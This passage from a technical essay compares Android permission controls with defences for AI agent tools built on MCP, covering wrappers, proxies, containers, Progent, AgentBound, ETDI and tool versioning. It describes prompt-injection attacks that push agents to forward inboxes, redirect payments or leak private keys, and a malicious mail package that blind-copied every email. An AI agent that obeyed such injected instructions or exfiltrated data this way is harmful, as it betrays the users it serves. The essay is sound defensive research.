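A better option for a dishonest tool is to add the outsider as a blind copy when it passes the message to the provider. The wrapper and proxy do not catch this because they examined the request before the tool changed it, and the container allows the connection because it goes to the right provider. Stopping this requires a check on the recipients after the tool has finished with the message.

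The provider could do this if the tool's key were valid only for certain recipients. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses a similar example to show how such a limit can get lost. A user permits one summary to be sent to Alice, and the system records that correctly, but then issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service can confirm that the credential is genuine, but the credential doesn't restrict the recipient to Alice.

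If the provider offers no narrower key, the company can run a small mail relay that holds the real key and accepts messages only for example.com. The tool gets access to the relay and nothing else, much as Dr. Android took away an app's Internet permission and sent its requests to Mr. Hide. This table assumes that the relay holds the only key:

| Event | Wrapper in the agent's process | Proxy | Container that allows only the mail provider | Relay that checks recipients |
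|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to write to an outsider | Stopped | Stopped | Goes through | Stopped |
| The tool sends a copy to another server | Goes through | Goes through | Stopped | Goes through |
| The tool adds an outsider as a blind copy | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through | Stopped |
| The tool tries to disable the check | Easy if the tool shares the process | Harder, unless the tool can edit the proxy's settings | Requires a flaw in the container | Requires a flaw in the relay |

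The container and the relay together cover the first three rows, if the container allows connections only to the relay. The wrapper is still useful because it can give the agent a clear explanation for a refusal.

The blind copy comes from a real case, described in ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025). In September 2025, someone published a mail tool called postmark-mcp, and a later version sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. Koi, the security company that found it, traced the theft to a single added line of code. Postmark, the mail provider whose name the package used, said it had nothing to do with the package. A rule on the agent's requests would have let all of those emails through, and so would a network rule that allowed connections to Postmark.

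### What to expect from the Android systems

If the Android experience carries over, a wrapper around tool calls should work well against mistakes and excessive requests. AppGuard controlled apps that collected too much data through ordinary method calls, and an agent that names the wrong recipient in a tool call is a similar case. This assumes that every call passes through the check and that its arguments contain the information needed to judge it.

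A wrapper will probably fail against hostile tool code that runs in the same process. On Android, an attacker generally needed native code to defeat the monitor. Many agents run in Python, where any code in the process can replace functions elsewhere in the program, so a hostile tool could defeat the wrapper without native code. Moving the wrapper to another process protects it, but a tool that keeps broad credentials can still misuse them without going through the check.

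Replacing a tool's original privilege with a narrower one, as Mr. Hide and Boxify did for Android apps, should give the most reliable protection. A hostile tool can still do whatever the narrower privilege allows.

### Progent and the agent's requests

Progent tests the expectation about excessive requests most directly. Its policies are lists of rules that allow or forbid a tool, with conditions on the arguments, such as a fixed recipient or a pattern that an address must match. Progent applies "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule covers. Ordinary code checks each call, so persuasive wording in an email can't change the result of the check.

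Somebody has to write these rules, and they differ for every task. Progent gives the job to a language model. Shi and colleagues use the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The model writes a first policy from the user's request, which allows only a search for that email.
2. The to-do list says to summarize recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes a wider policy that allows the agent to read emails and send Slack messages.
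3. A program called an SMT solver, which can prove whether one set of conditions includes another, finds that the new policy allows more than the old one. Progent therefore requires approval.
4. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes limiting messages to that name. The solver finds that this only removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
5. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if this fools the model into proposing a rule for sending email, the solver flags the rule as an expansion, and whoever approves expansions can refuse.

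Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, with hostile instructions planted in the data. Progent cut the attack success rate against a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% with no defense to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many of its legitimate tasks as it did without Progent. On ASB, a second benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

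In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the first policy without updates reduced successful attacks to 2.5%, and careful human review reduced them to zero. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few decisions to make. Many Android users ignored the permissions on the installation screen, but Progent users would get fewer questions, each about something the agent needed for its current task.

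The comparison with a coarser defense also supports fine-grained permissions. One of the older methods in the test removed whole tools that a task didn't seem to need, without looking at their arguments. It blocked more legitimate work than Progent and stopped fewer attacks, because whether a tool like send_email is dangerous depends on the recipient.

Shi and colleagues also connected Progent to existing agent software. They used the library mode for LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and the proxy mode for OpenHands, a coding agent. In each case, about 1% of attacks still succeeded. The check worked about as well in a proxy as in the agent's process, which makes sense because these attacks targeted the agent and none of the tools tried to tamper with the check.

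The main limit of the evidence is that Shi and colleagues didn't test whether a tool did more than the agent requested. They assumed that attackers could control the data a tool returns but not the agent's internals. They chose to check tool calls because "all external effects of an agent occur through them". This is true of the effects an agent chooses, but a mail tool that blind-copies an extra recipient on its own has an effect the agent never chose. Most of the remaining failures on ASB occurred when the policy model allowed attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

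Progent also can't stop an attack that needs only the permissions the task requires, such as a web page that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one seller's product. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results may loosen the rules through the update mechanism. The second risk is real when updates that expand permissions take effect automatically, because Progent's solver can identify an expansion but can't determine whether the user would want it.

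Limits that span several calls are harder to enforce. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and passes the job to two other agents. If each of them may buy one item, they can buy two without either breaking its own rule. A retry after a timeout can cause the same problem, because the first purchase may have gone through. As with AppGuard's limit on premium texts, the system has to check the limit and deduct each purchase from it in a single step. Here, all the agents have to share one record of what remains.

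### What tool servers can reach

How much a hostile or faulty tool can do depends on what its process can access. Li and colleagues searched the code of 2,562 MCP servers for calls that use sensitive resources. Bühler and colleagues had a language model list the capabilities that 296 of the most popular servers needed.

| Resource | Li and colleagues: 2,562 servers | Bühler and colleagues: 296 popular servers |
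|---|---|---|
| Network | 1,438 (56%) | 83.1% for outgoing connections |
| Files | 613 (24%) | 74.1% read, 49.3% write |
| System functions, such as starting programs | 1,237 (48%) | Not directly comparable |
| Environment variables | Part of system functions | 79.6% read |

Environment variables are settings a program receives when it starts, and developers often use them to pass in keys and passwords. The figures from the two studies show that cutting off all access to the network or files would break many tools, just as a ban on native code would have broken many Android apps. They don't show that tools have more access than they need, since a web search tool, for example, has to use the network. The studies also used different methods and samples, so the gap between their figures doesn't show that servers came to need more access.

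Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, looked for servers that could do more than their purpose required. They catalogued 21,097 servers and examined 4,806 that they could run and classify. Of these, 787 (16.4%) could work with files although file handling wasn't their stated purpose. This is only a rough sign of excess, because a tool with another purpose may still have good reason to save its data.

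The stronger evidence is 150 confirmed cases in which particular arguments made a tool act outside its intended scope. One was in Anthropic's Git server, which lets agents manage the history of a software project. Its git_add tool was supposed to record files from the project folder, but it didn't check where a file was. An agent that had read hostile instructions could give git_add the path of a private key elsewhere on the computer, then use another tool to display the recorded key. A user who approved both calls would have approved displaying the key. Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

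A wrapper can see most attacks of this kind, because the dangerous path is usually in the agent's request. In 144 of the 150 cases, the researchers could pass the path as a plain argument, so a rule that confined paths to the project folder would probably have stopped most of them. In the other 6, they had to put the path inside a document, such as a Word file or a 3D model, where a simple check on arguments would miss it.

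To confirm a case, Huang and colleagues normally ran three tests. The attack had to reveal a planted secret when the server ran without restrictions. In a sandbox, which restricts the server's access to files, the same attack had to fail and a legitimate request had to work. All 150 cases passed, but a case the sandbox failed to stop wouldn't have counted, so the result doesn't measure how often sandboxes succeed. It does show that file limits can stop these attacks without breaking the legitimate request tested in each case.

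Some tools also have effects their descriptions don't mention. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare the descriptions and code of 19,200 tools, and found mismatches in 1,907. About a quarter of these, roughly 470 tools or 2.5% of the total, had undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data or sending information elsewhere. Many of these effects may be harmless, but a policy writer who relies on the description won't know about them, and they won't appear in the agent's request.

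### AgentBound and the tool's process

AgentBound gives each MCP server an Android-style manifest, a file that lists the general capabilities the server needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. Bühler and colleagues started from Android's permissions, dropped those that make sense only on a phone, merged some others and added a few for desktop computers, ending up with fewer than 20.

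The manifest alone is as broad as an Android permission. When the agent starts the server, a server that may read files also needs permission for a particular folder, and one that may use the network needs permission for particular addresses. The user approves these permissions, and AgentBound starts the server in a container with access to nothing else. The server's code stays unchanged, as an app's code did in Boxify.

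For the mail tool, the manifest would list outgoing connections and access to the environment variable that holds the key. The user would approve the mail provider's hostname. AgentBound looks up the hostname's IP addresses, allows them in the container's firewall and blocks all other traffic. Like Dr. Android's InternetURL permission, this limits where the tool can connect but not what it sends there.

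Bühler and colleagues also used language models to write the manifests from the servers' code, and they report an accuracy of 80.9%. They sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% didn't reply. About 17 accepted the manifest and 4 rejected it, so the accuracy figure is based on only about 21 replies.

They also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and compared them with the automatic ones. The two agreed on 787 of 816 individual decisions (96.4%), but high agreement is easy to reach because most of the possible capabilities don't apply to a given server. The entire manifest matched for 28 of the 48 servers. Most errors were missing capabilities, which would break a feature but wouldn't give the tool extra access. RefineDroid's domain lists tended to err in the other direction.

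AgentBound's security test used 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped the attacks from 8 of them and missed those from 5. The last server combined several attacks, only some of which AgentBound could stop.

In one successful case, the container blocked a Google Maps server's hidden code from connecting to a different address when it ran, because the container allowed connections only to Google's address. A wrapper around the agent's calls would have missed the switch, because the agent was only asking about a place on a map.

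In one failure, the description of a server for telling the time included an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency payments to a particular account whenever the model used a separate payment tool. The time server did nothing forbidden, and the payment tool made an ordinary payment. A container can't stop this, but a Progent rule that fixed the recipient could. Even a perfectly contained tool can harm the user through the text it gives the agent, so the agent's calls still need to be checked.

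Bühler and colleagues conclude that AgentBound prevented every attack that used system resources and went beyond the server's permissions. This is nearly true by definition, since attacks that stay within those permissions don't count. They also wrote the manifests for 10 of the 14 servers by hand during the tests. The results are therefore good evidence that the container enforces its limits, but weaker evidence that users would choose the right limits.

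In tests, the container added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's startup and less than a millisecond to each operation afterwards. A single response from a language model usually takes longer than either delay.

*ActPlane* (2026) points out that the operating system's controls restrict access to resources rather than particular actions, and that they return obscure errors which can confuse an agent. Progent can reply that a recipient isn't allowed and suggest trying something else, but a connection blocked by the operating system may look like a network fault, so the agent might retry several times or look for another route. *ActPlane* also explains that checking calls isn't enough by itself, because a running tool can start another program that never passes through the check.

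*ToolGuardian* (2026) combines the two approaches. It vets a tool before use, checks each call against the task, and compares the tool's observed behavior with what its supplier declared or the task allowed. In the mail example, a connection to an undeclared server would count as a mismatch even though the agent's request was correct.

### Who has to add the check

Android checks permissions whether or not an app's developer wants it to, but MCP has no equivalent. According to TechInformed, the specification states that the protocol can't enforce consent, privacy or tool safety, and leaves these to the people who build agents and servers. The US National Security Agency published guidance on this, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, in May 2026. TechInformed reports that the agency criticized weak access controls, poor approval procedures and limited logging.

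*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that 62.8% of the applications ran tools at the model's request without requiring approval. Approval isn't the same as a policy check, and users who were asked about every call would soon click "yes" out of habit. But if an application has neither, an attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection can use any tool that is switched on.

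The same study found that 81.1% of applications used one of MCP's official software kits to communicate with servers. A check built into those kits could reach most applications without each developer writing one. The remaining 18.9% had written their own communication code and would need a proxy or a separate change.

Suppliers and users often give a tool broader credentials than it needs. *MCP-38* (2026) gives the example of email summarizers that can also send and delete messages. If the mail service offers a read-only key, replacing the broad one stops the tool from sending unwanted messages, whether the request comes from a misled agent or the tool's own code. This also doesn't require intercepting calls.

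*ToolHive* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source program that runs every MCP server in its own container, so a company no longer has to build that layer itself. The company still has to decide which files, addresses and keys each tool should get.

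## When wrapped agent tools change: versions, descriptions and signatures

Permissions that suit a tool today may not suit its next version. On Android, every update to a rewritten app needed another rewrite, because the new package came with the developer's signature. Most agent tools don't have that problem, but a policy for any tool can still go out of date, because it relies on names and arguments that the supplier can change.

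### Altered packages, proxied packages and remote tools

If a company edits a tool's package to add a check, the package no longer matches any hash or signature the supplier published. The supplier's next release won't contain the check, so the company has to repeat the edit for every release. The problem is milder than on Android because a laptop or server doesn't usually require an update to have the same signature as the installed program, so the company doesn't have to uninstall the tool and lose its data.

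If the check is in a proxy, the supplier's package is unchanged. Updates install normally, and the agent's calls still go through the proxy.

With a remote tool, the company has no package. The tool's owner can change the code on its own server at any time, even between two calls from the same agent, and the company can't keep using the old version.

### How a policy depends on a tool's definition

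In all three cases, a policy on the agent's requests works roughly like this:

1. The server supplies each tool's definition (its name, description and schema).
2. Someone reads the definition and writes a rule that refers to the tool and some of its arguments by name.
3. Later, the model reads the definition, which may have changed by then, and writes a call to match it.
4. The wrapper finds the rule for that tool name, looks up the arguments the rule mentions and compares their values with the limits.
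5. The server's code decides what the call actually does.

If a tool is renamed, the wrapper finds no rule for it in step 4, and if an argument is renamed, the wrapper finds no value to check. A new description can lead the model to fill in the same arguments differently. If only the code changes, the wrapper approves the same call as before, but the call may do something different.

Suppliers also merge tools. In October 2025, GitHub (2025) combined the pull request tools in its MCP server into fewer, more powerful ones, and the change took effect on its local and remote servers at the same time. A company that had allowed one of the old tools and forbidden another could no longer distinguish them by name and would have to check arguments instead.

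### A mail rule after an update

The rule that limits the mail tool to example.com checks that every address in the arguments "to", "cc" and "bcc" ends in "@example.com". The supplier might later rename "to" as "recipients", add "archive_to" for an address that receives an archive copy, or add "priority" for marking urgent mail. The wrapper can ignore arguments it doesn't recognize or refuse any call that contains one.

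| Change and call | Right decision | Unknown arguments allowed | Unknown arguments refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to" renamed; mail to Alice at example.com | Allow | Allows | Blocks wrongly |
| "to" renamed; mail to an outsider | Block | Allows wrongly | Blocks |
| "archive_to" added; archive copy to an outsider | Block | Allows wrongly | Blocks |
| "priority" added; urgent mail to Alice | Allow | Allows | Blocks wrongly |

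Refusing unknown arguments is the better default for a tool that can send data out or delete it. Someone can report the error from a wrongly blocked call, but a wrongly allowed call may go unnoticed. Dr. Android failed safely for a similar reason.

A proxy can avoid some of the wrong blocks by still showing the model the old definition. The model then never fills in "priority", and mail to Alice goes through without it. This works only while the server still accepts the old calls, so it doesn't help if the supplier has renamed the "to" parameter.

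Neither setting helps when the supplier changes what happens if an argument is missing. Kim and Kang (2026) compared two versions of GitHub's server in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*. When a call to create a repository omitted the "private" argument, version 1.3.0 requested a public repository and version 1.4.0 a private one. The newer behavior is safer, but if the company goes back to the older version after a fault, a call that the model wrote to create a private repository can create a public one. A rule requiring the call to include the "private" argument prevents this.

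### Compatible changes that allow more

Programmers call a schema change compatible if the new schema accepts every call the old one did. A policy author needs to know roughly the reverse, whether the old schema accepted every call the new one does, because nobody considered the newly accepted calls when writing the rule.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives an example from Desktop Commander, a tool that runs commands on the user's computer. Version 0.1.34 accepted a command and a time limit, and refused any other argument. Version 0.1.35 also accepted "shell", which chooses the program that interprets the command. Old calls still worked, but a rule written for one interpreter may not be safe for another, since the same text can do different things in each.

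A comparison of 604 successive releases of 39 MCP packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026, found 1,197 cases in which a tool's input schema changed from one release to the next. Of these changes, 580 were compatible, and 412 of those allowed something the earlier schema did not.

Many of the 412 changes were probably harmless, such as an extra option for sorting results. But checking by hand, the researchers found at least 76 compatible changes that added or widened an argument controlling where data goes, what the tool acts on or how it runs. These were concentrated in a few products. An automatic labeler had flagged 84 changes, all in six third-party servers and none in the official reference servers, and 62 of them were in two packages. A company's upkeep will therefore depend heavily on which tools it uses.

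### How often tools change

Over longer periods, most tools seem to change or disappear. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 versions. By the latest version, suppliers had modified 32.5% of their original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. The modifications include changes to descriptions, which may not affect a rule about a tool's arguments.

Two studies of the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, appear to disagree. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found that 51.1% of servers with more than one version had changed their advertised description, packages or network addresses. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed the registry for 89 days and found that 75.2% of servers never changed their record.

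The difference comes mostly from which servers each study counted. Kraishan's 51.1% is 4,547 of 8,900 servers, but the registry listed 21,643, so about 21% of all listed servers had changed. The 89-day study's figure is also somewhat low, because most of the servers joined during the study and had less time to change. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so neither figure measures how often a policy would need correcting.

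An unchanged version number is weak evidence that a remote service still behaves the same way. *ProbeID* (2026) reports repeating the same calls to tools on 16 servers over several weeks. Seven tools later gave results that differed from those at the start of the study, although every recorded server version stayed the same. The count doesn't mean that seven tools had become unsafe, since one of them reported current conditions, which are supposed to change.

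### What MCP says about notice

The current Model Context Protocol specification lets a server's set of tools change. When it does, a server that has declared support for change notices "should" send one, but only to clients that have subscribed. The notice contains only the message type, "notifications/tools/list_changed", so the client has to request the list again and work out what changed.

A tool definition has fields for a name, title, description, icons, input and output schemas, and annotations about the tool's behavior, but none for a version or a signature. Clients must treat the annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server.

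Since July 2026, servers must also state how long a client may treat a list of tools as fresh. McCaffrey (2026) proposed this in *TTL for List Results*, partly because many clients and servers had trouble keeping open the long-lived connections that notices require. She calls the period "a freshness estimate, not a guarantee". In her example the period is five minutes, so a client that receives no notices could rely on an outdated list for up to five minutes.

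The registry's rules cover servers as a whole. According to Model Context Protocol, each publication needs a unique version string, and the supplier can't change the published record afterwards. But the owner of a remote server can still change the code at the recorded address. Kraishan also found 370 servers that kept their name but moved to a different host in a later version. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

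*MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility* (Vaughan, 2026) describes proposed guidance under which suppliers would keep tool names the same across minor versions and release a new major version when a schema change breaks old calls. This would help with renamed arguments. It wouldn't have required a major version for Desktop Commander's "shell", because that change broke no old calls.

Client software rarely compensates for these gaps. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP clients, toolkits and scanners in September 2026. They could determine how six handled a schema that had changed to allow more, and none of those six asked the user to approve the tool again. Microsoft's VS Code, for example, identifies a tool by its name, so the old approval still applies. Vercel's toolkit can report changed definitions, but only if the developer turns this on.

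### Postmark-mcp and the choice of version

A company that runs a tool itself can pin it, which means choosing one version and staying on it. For many packages, this only requires adding the version number to the command that starts the server. Chi says in *Pin your MCP server versions* that most getting-started guides leave the number out, so people who copy the command may get a different version later.

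The postmark-mcp package shows the benefit of pinning. Koi reports that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly, and that 1.0.16 added only the line that blind-copied every email. Comparing tool definitions wouldn't have revealed the change, because the definition stayed the same. A company that had pinned 1.0.15 would have been safe, but one that first installed and pinned 1.0.16 would have kept the malicious code. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but that didn't remove copies already installed.

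Koi estimated that about 300 organizations were using the package, based on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that a fifth were active. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 total downloads since the developer uploaded the package on September 15, 2025. As with AppGuard's million downloads, these figures don't show how many people used the software, so the number of victims is unknown.

OSV, a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, has an entry for the package dated September 26, 11 days after the upload (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). A company that waited two weeks before installing any new release would have avoided the harmful version. This is only one case, and Koi might have taken longer to find a better-hidden theft.

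Packages from legitimate suppliers can turn harmful too. OSV (2025) lists as malicious versions 2.4.10 to 2.4.12 of an MCP server package from Postman (a different company from Postmark). The entry links to reports on Shai-Hulud, an attack in November 2025 that compromised many npm packages. Staying on an earlier version would have avoided the malicious releases, but checking that the package name belonged to the right company would not have.

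However, pinning and waiting also keep old flaws in place. Kim and Kang found that the November 2025 version of MCP's reference Git server would create a file when given a specially written argument, while the December version refused. Version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database tool, could change data even in read-only mode, but version 0.22.6 could not. In both cases, the fix left the relevant definition unchanged, so a company comparing definitions would not have learned that it needed the update.

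If the company waits 14 days after each release and then takes 3 days to test it, every security fix arrives 17 days late. The company can shorten the delay by installing announced security fixes immediately, if the supplier identifies them and someone reads the announcements. For a remote tool, both fixes and harmful changes arrive as soon as the owner installs them.

### Signed definitions and ETDI

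In June 2025, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed adding signatures and versions to MCP's tool definitions. The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface works like this:

1. The supplier signs the whole definition, including the version and the permissions the tool needs.
2. The client checks the signature with the supplier's public key, and rejects the tool if the check fails.
3. If the tool or its version is new, the client asks the user to approve it.
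4. If the version is the same but the content differs from the approved copy, the client reports possible tampering and asks again.
5. The client stores the approved version, its permissions and a hash of the definition.

This would catch a definition that changes after approval, including one with new instructions hidden in its description. But a signature shows only who published a definition and that nobody has altered it since. As with Android's certificates, it doesn't show that the author is honest or that the code matches the definition.

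ETDI can include a hash of the formal description of the service behind the tool, so changing that interface also requires a new version. The theft in postmark-mcp didn't need a new interface, because mail services already accept blind copies. A client that accepted only Postmark's key would have rejected the package as an imitation, but one that accepted any developer's key would have let it through. Users had no genuine package on npm to compare it with, because Postmark hadn't published its own MCP server there.

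ETDI also asks the user about every new version, which could mean a lot of questions. Ameur and colleagues counted how many approvals different rules would have required for existing tools in their sample:

| When the client asks again | Approvals requested | Compatible changes that allow more, accepted without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of the definition changes | 2,004 | 0 |
| The input schema changes | 1,197 | 0 |
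| Old calls may stop working | 617 | 412 |
| The new schema may allow more (SchemaCaps) | 645 | 0 |

SchemaCaps would have produced about a third as many prompts as a rule that prompts on every change. It avoids many prompts by ignoring descriptions, and 807 of the 2,004 changes affected only a description or title. Ignoring descriptions is risky because a hostile one can mislead the model. A company could reduce the risk by having its staff review new descriptions, since staff can judge them better than an ordinary user can.

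MCP has not adopted any of these ideas. A separate proposal, SEP-1766, would require servers to publish a hash of every tool. MCP Hangar's *Preemptive Implementation of SEP-1766 (Digest Pinning) and SEP-1763 (Interceptor Framework)* (2026) described it as still open on May 1, 2026. Model Context Protocol's (2026) list of changes for the July revision includes neither tool signatures nor tool versions. In August, Sharif submitted *MCPS* (2026), a revised draft that also includes signed definitions, to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body.

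### Where agent tools are easier to maintain

Agent tools publish machine-readable interfaces, so a proxy can request a tool's new schema and compare it with the old one. SchemaCaps took a median of 22 milliseconds, and at most 10.5 seconds, to decide about a changed tool. Such checks can be wrong. In a benchmark of 600 artificial changes, an earlier version of SchemaCaps's rule accepted 27 that allowed more than before, and the researchers then corrected the rule.

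Suppliers may also help, as app developers did when they built Microsoft's management library into their apps. Glama's *Tool Renaming Guide*, a copy of GitHub's instructions for developers of its MCP server, tells them to register the old name whenever they rename a tool, for example from "get_issue" to "issue_read", so that users' settings keep working. Registering the old name doesn't automatically update a company's proxy, so a rule there that forbids "get_issue" won't match a call to "issue_read". GitLab's *Establish a versioning system for MCP tools* sets out a plan to support the current and previous versions of each tool, which would give policy authors time to adjust.

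Finally, a company controls its own installations, so it can run a new version of a tool beside the old one, test both with the same allowed and forbidden calls, and correct the policy before any agent uses the update. The advantage is smaller for a remote tool, because the company can run these tests only after the change has reached its agents.

### Predictions and how to test them

These differences suggest that signatures will cause little trouble for agent tools and that most of the maintenance will be on policies. The thresholds below are judgments, chosen so that a study could prove each prediction wrong.

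- **Installing updates:** A proxy will hardly ever stop an unaltered package from updating. To test this, install several hundred updates with and without a proxy. The prediction is wrong if the proxy causes more than 1% to fail.
- **Policy upkeep:** If a company keeps its third-party tools up to date, at least a tenth of its rules on arguments will need correcting within a year. The prediction is wrong if the company's records show a smaller share.
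- **Unknown arguments:** Wrappers that allow unknown arguments will miss forbidden calls that stricter wrappers block, while the stricter ones will block more valid calls. The 76 changes that Ameur and colleagues identified could serve as a test set. The prediction is wrong if either difference fails to appear.
- **Harmful updates:** When a tool turns harmful in an update, its definition will usually stay the same. Researchers could compare the definitions before and after for every such package in OSV's database. The prediction is wrong if more than half changed.
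- **Notice from remote tools:** Remote servers will announce fewer than half of the changes to their tool definitions. A client could subscribe to notices from several hundred servers, request their lists every hour for six months and compare the two records. The prediction is wrong if notices accompany half or more of the changes.
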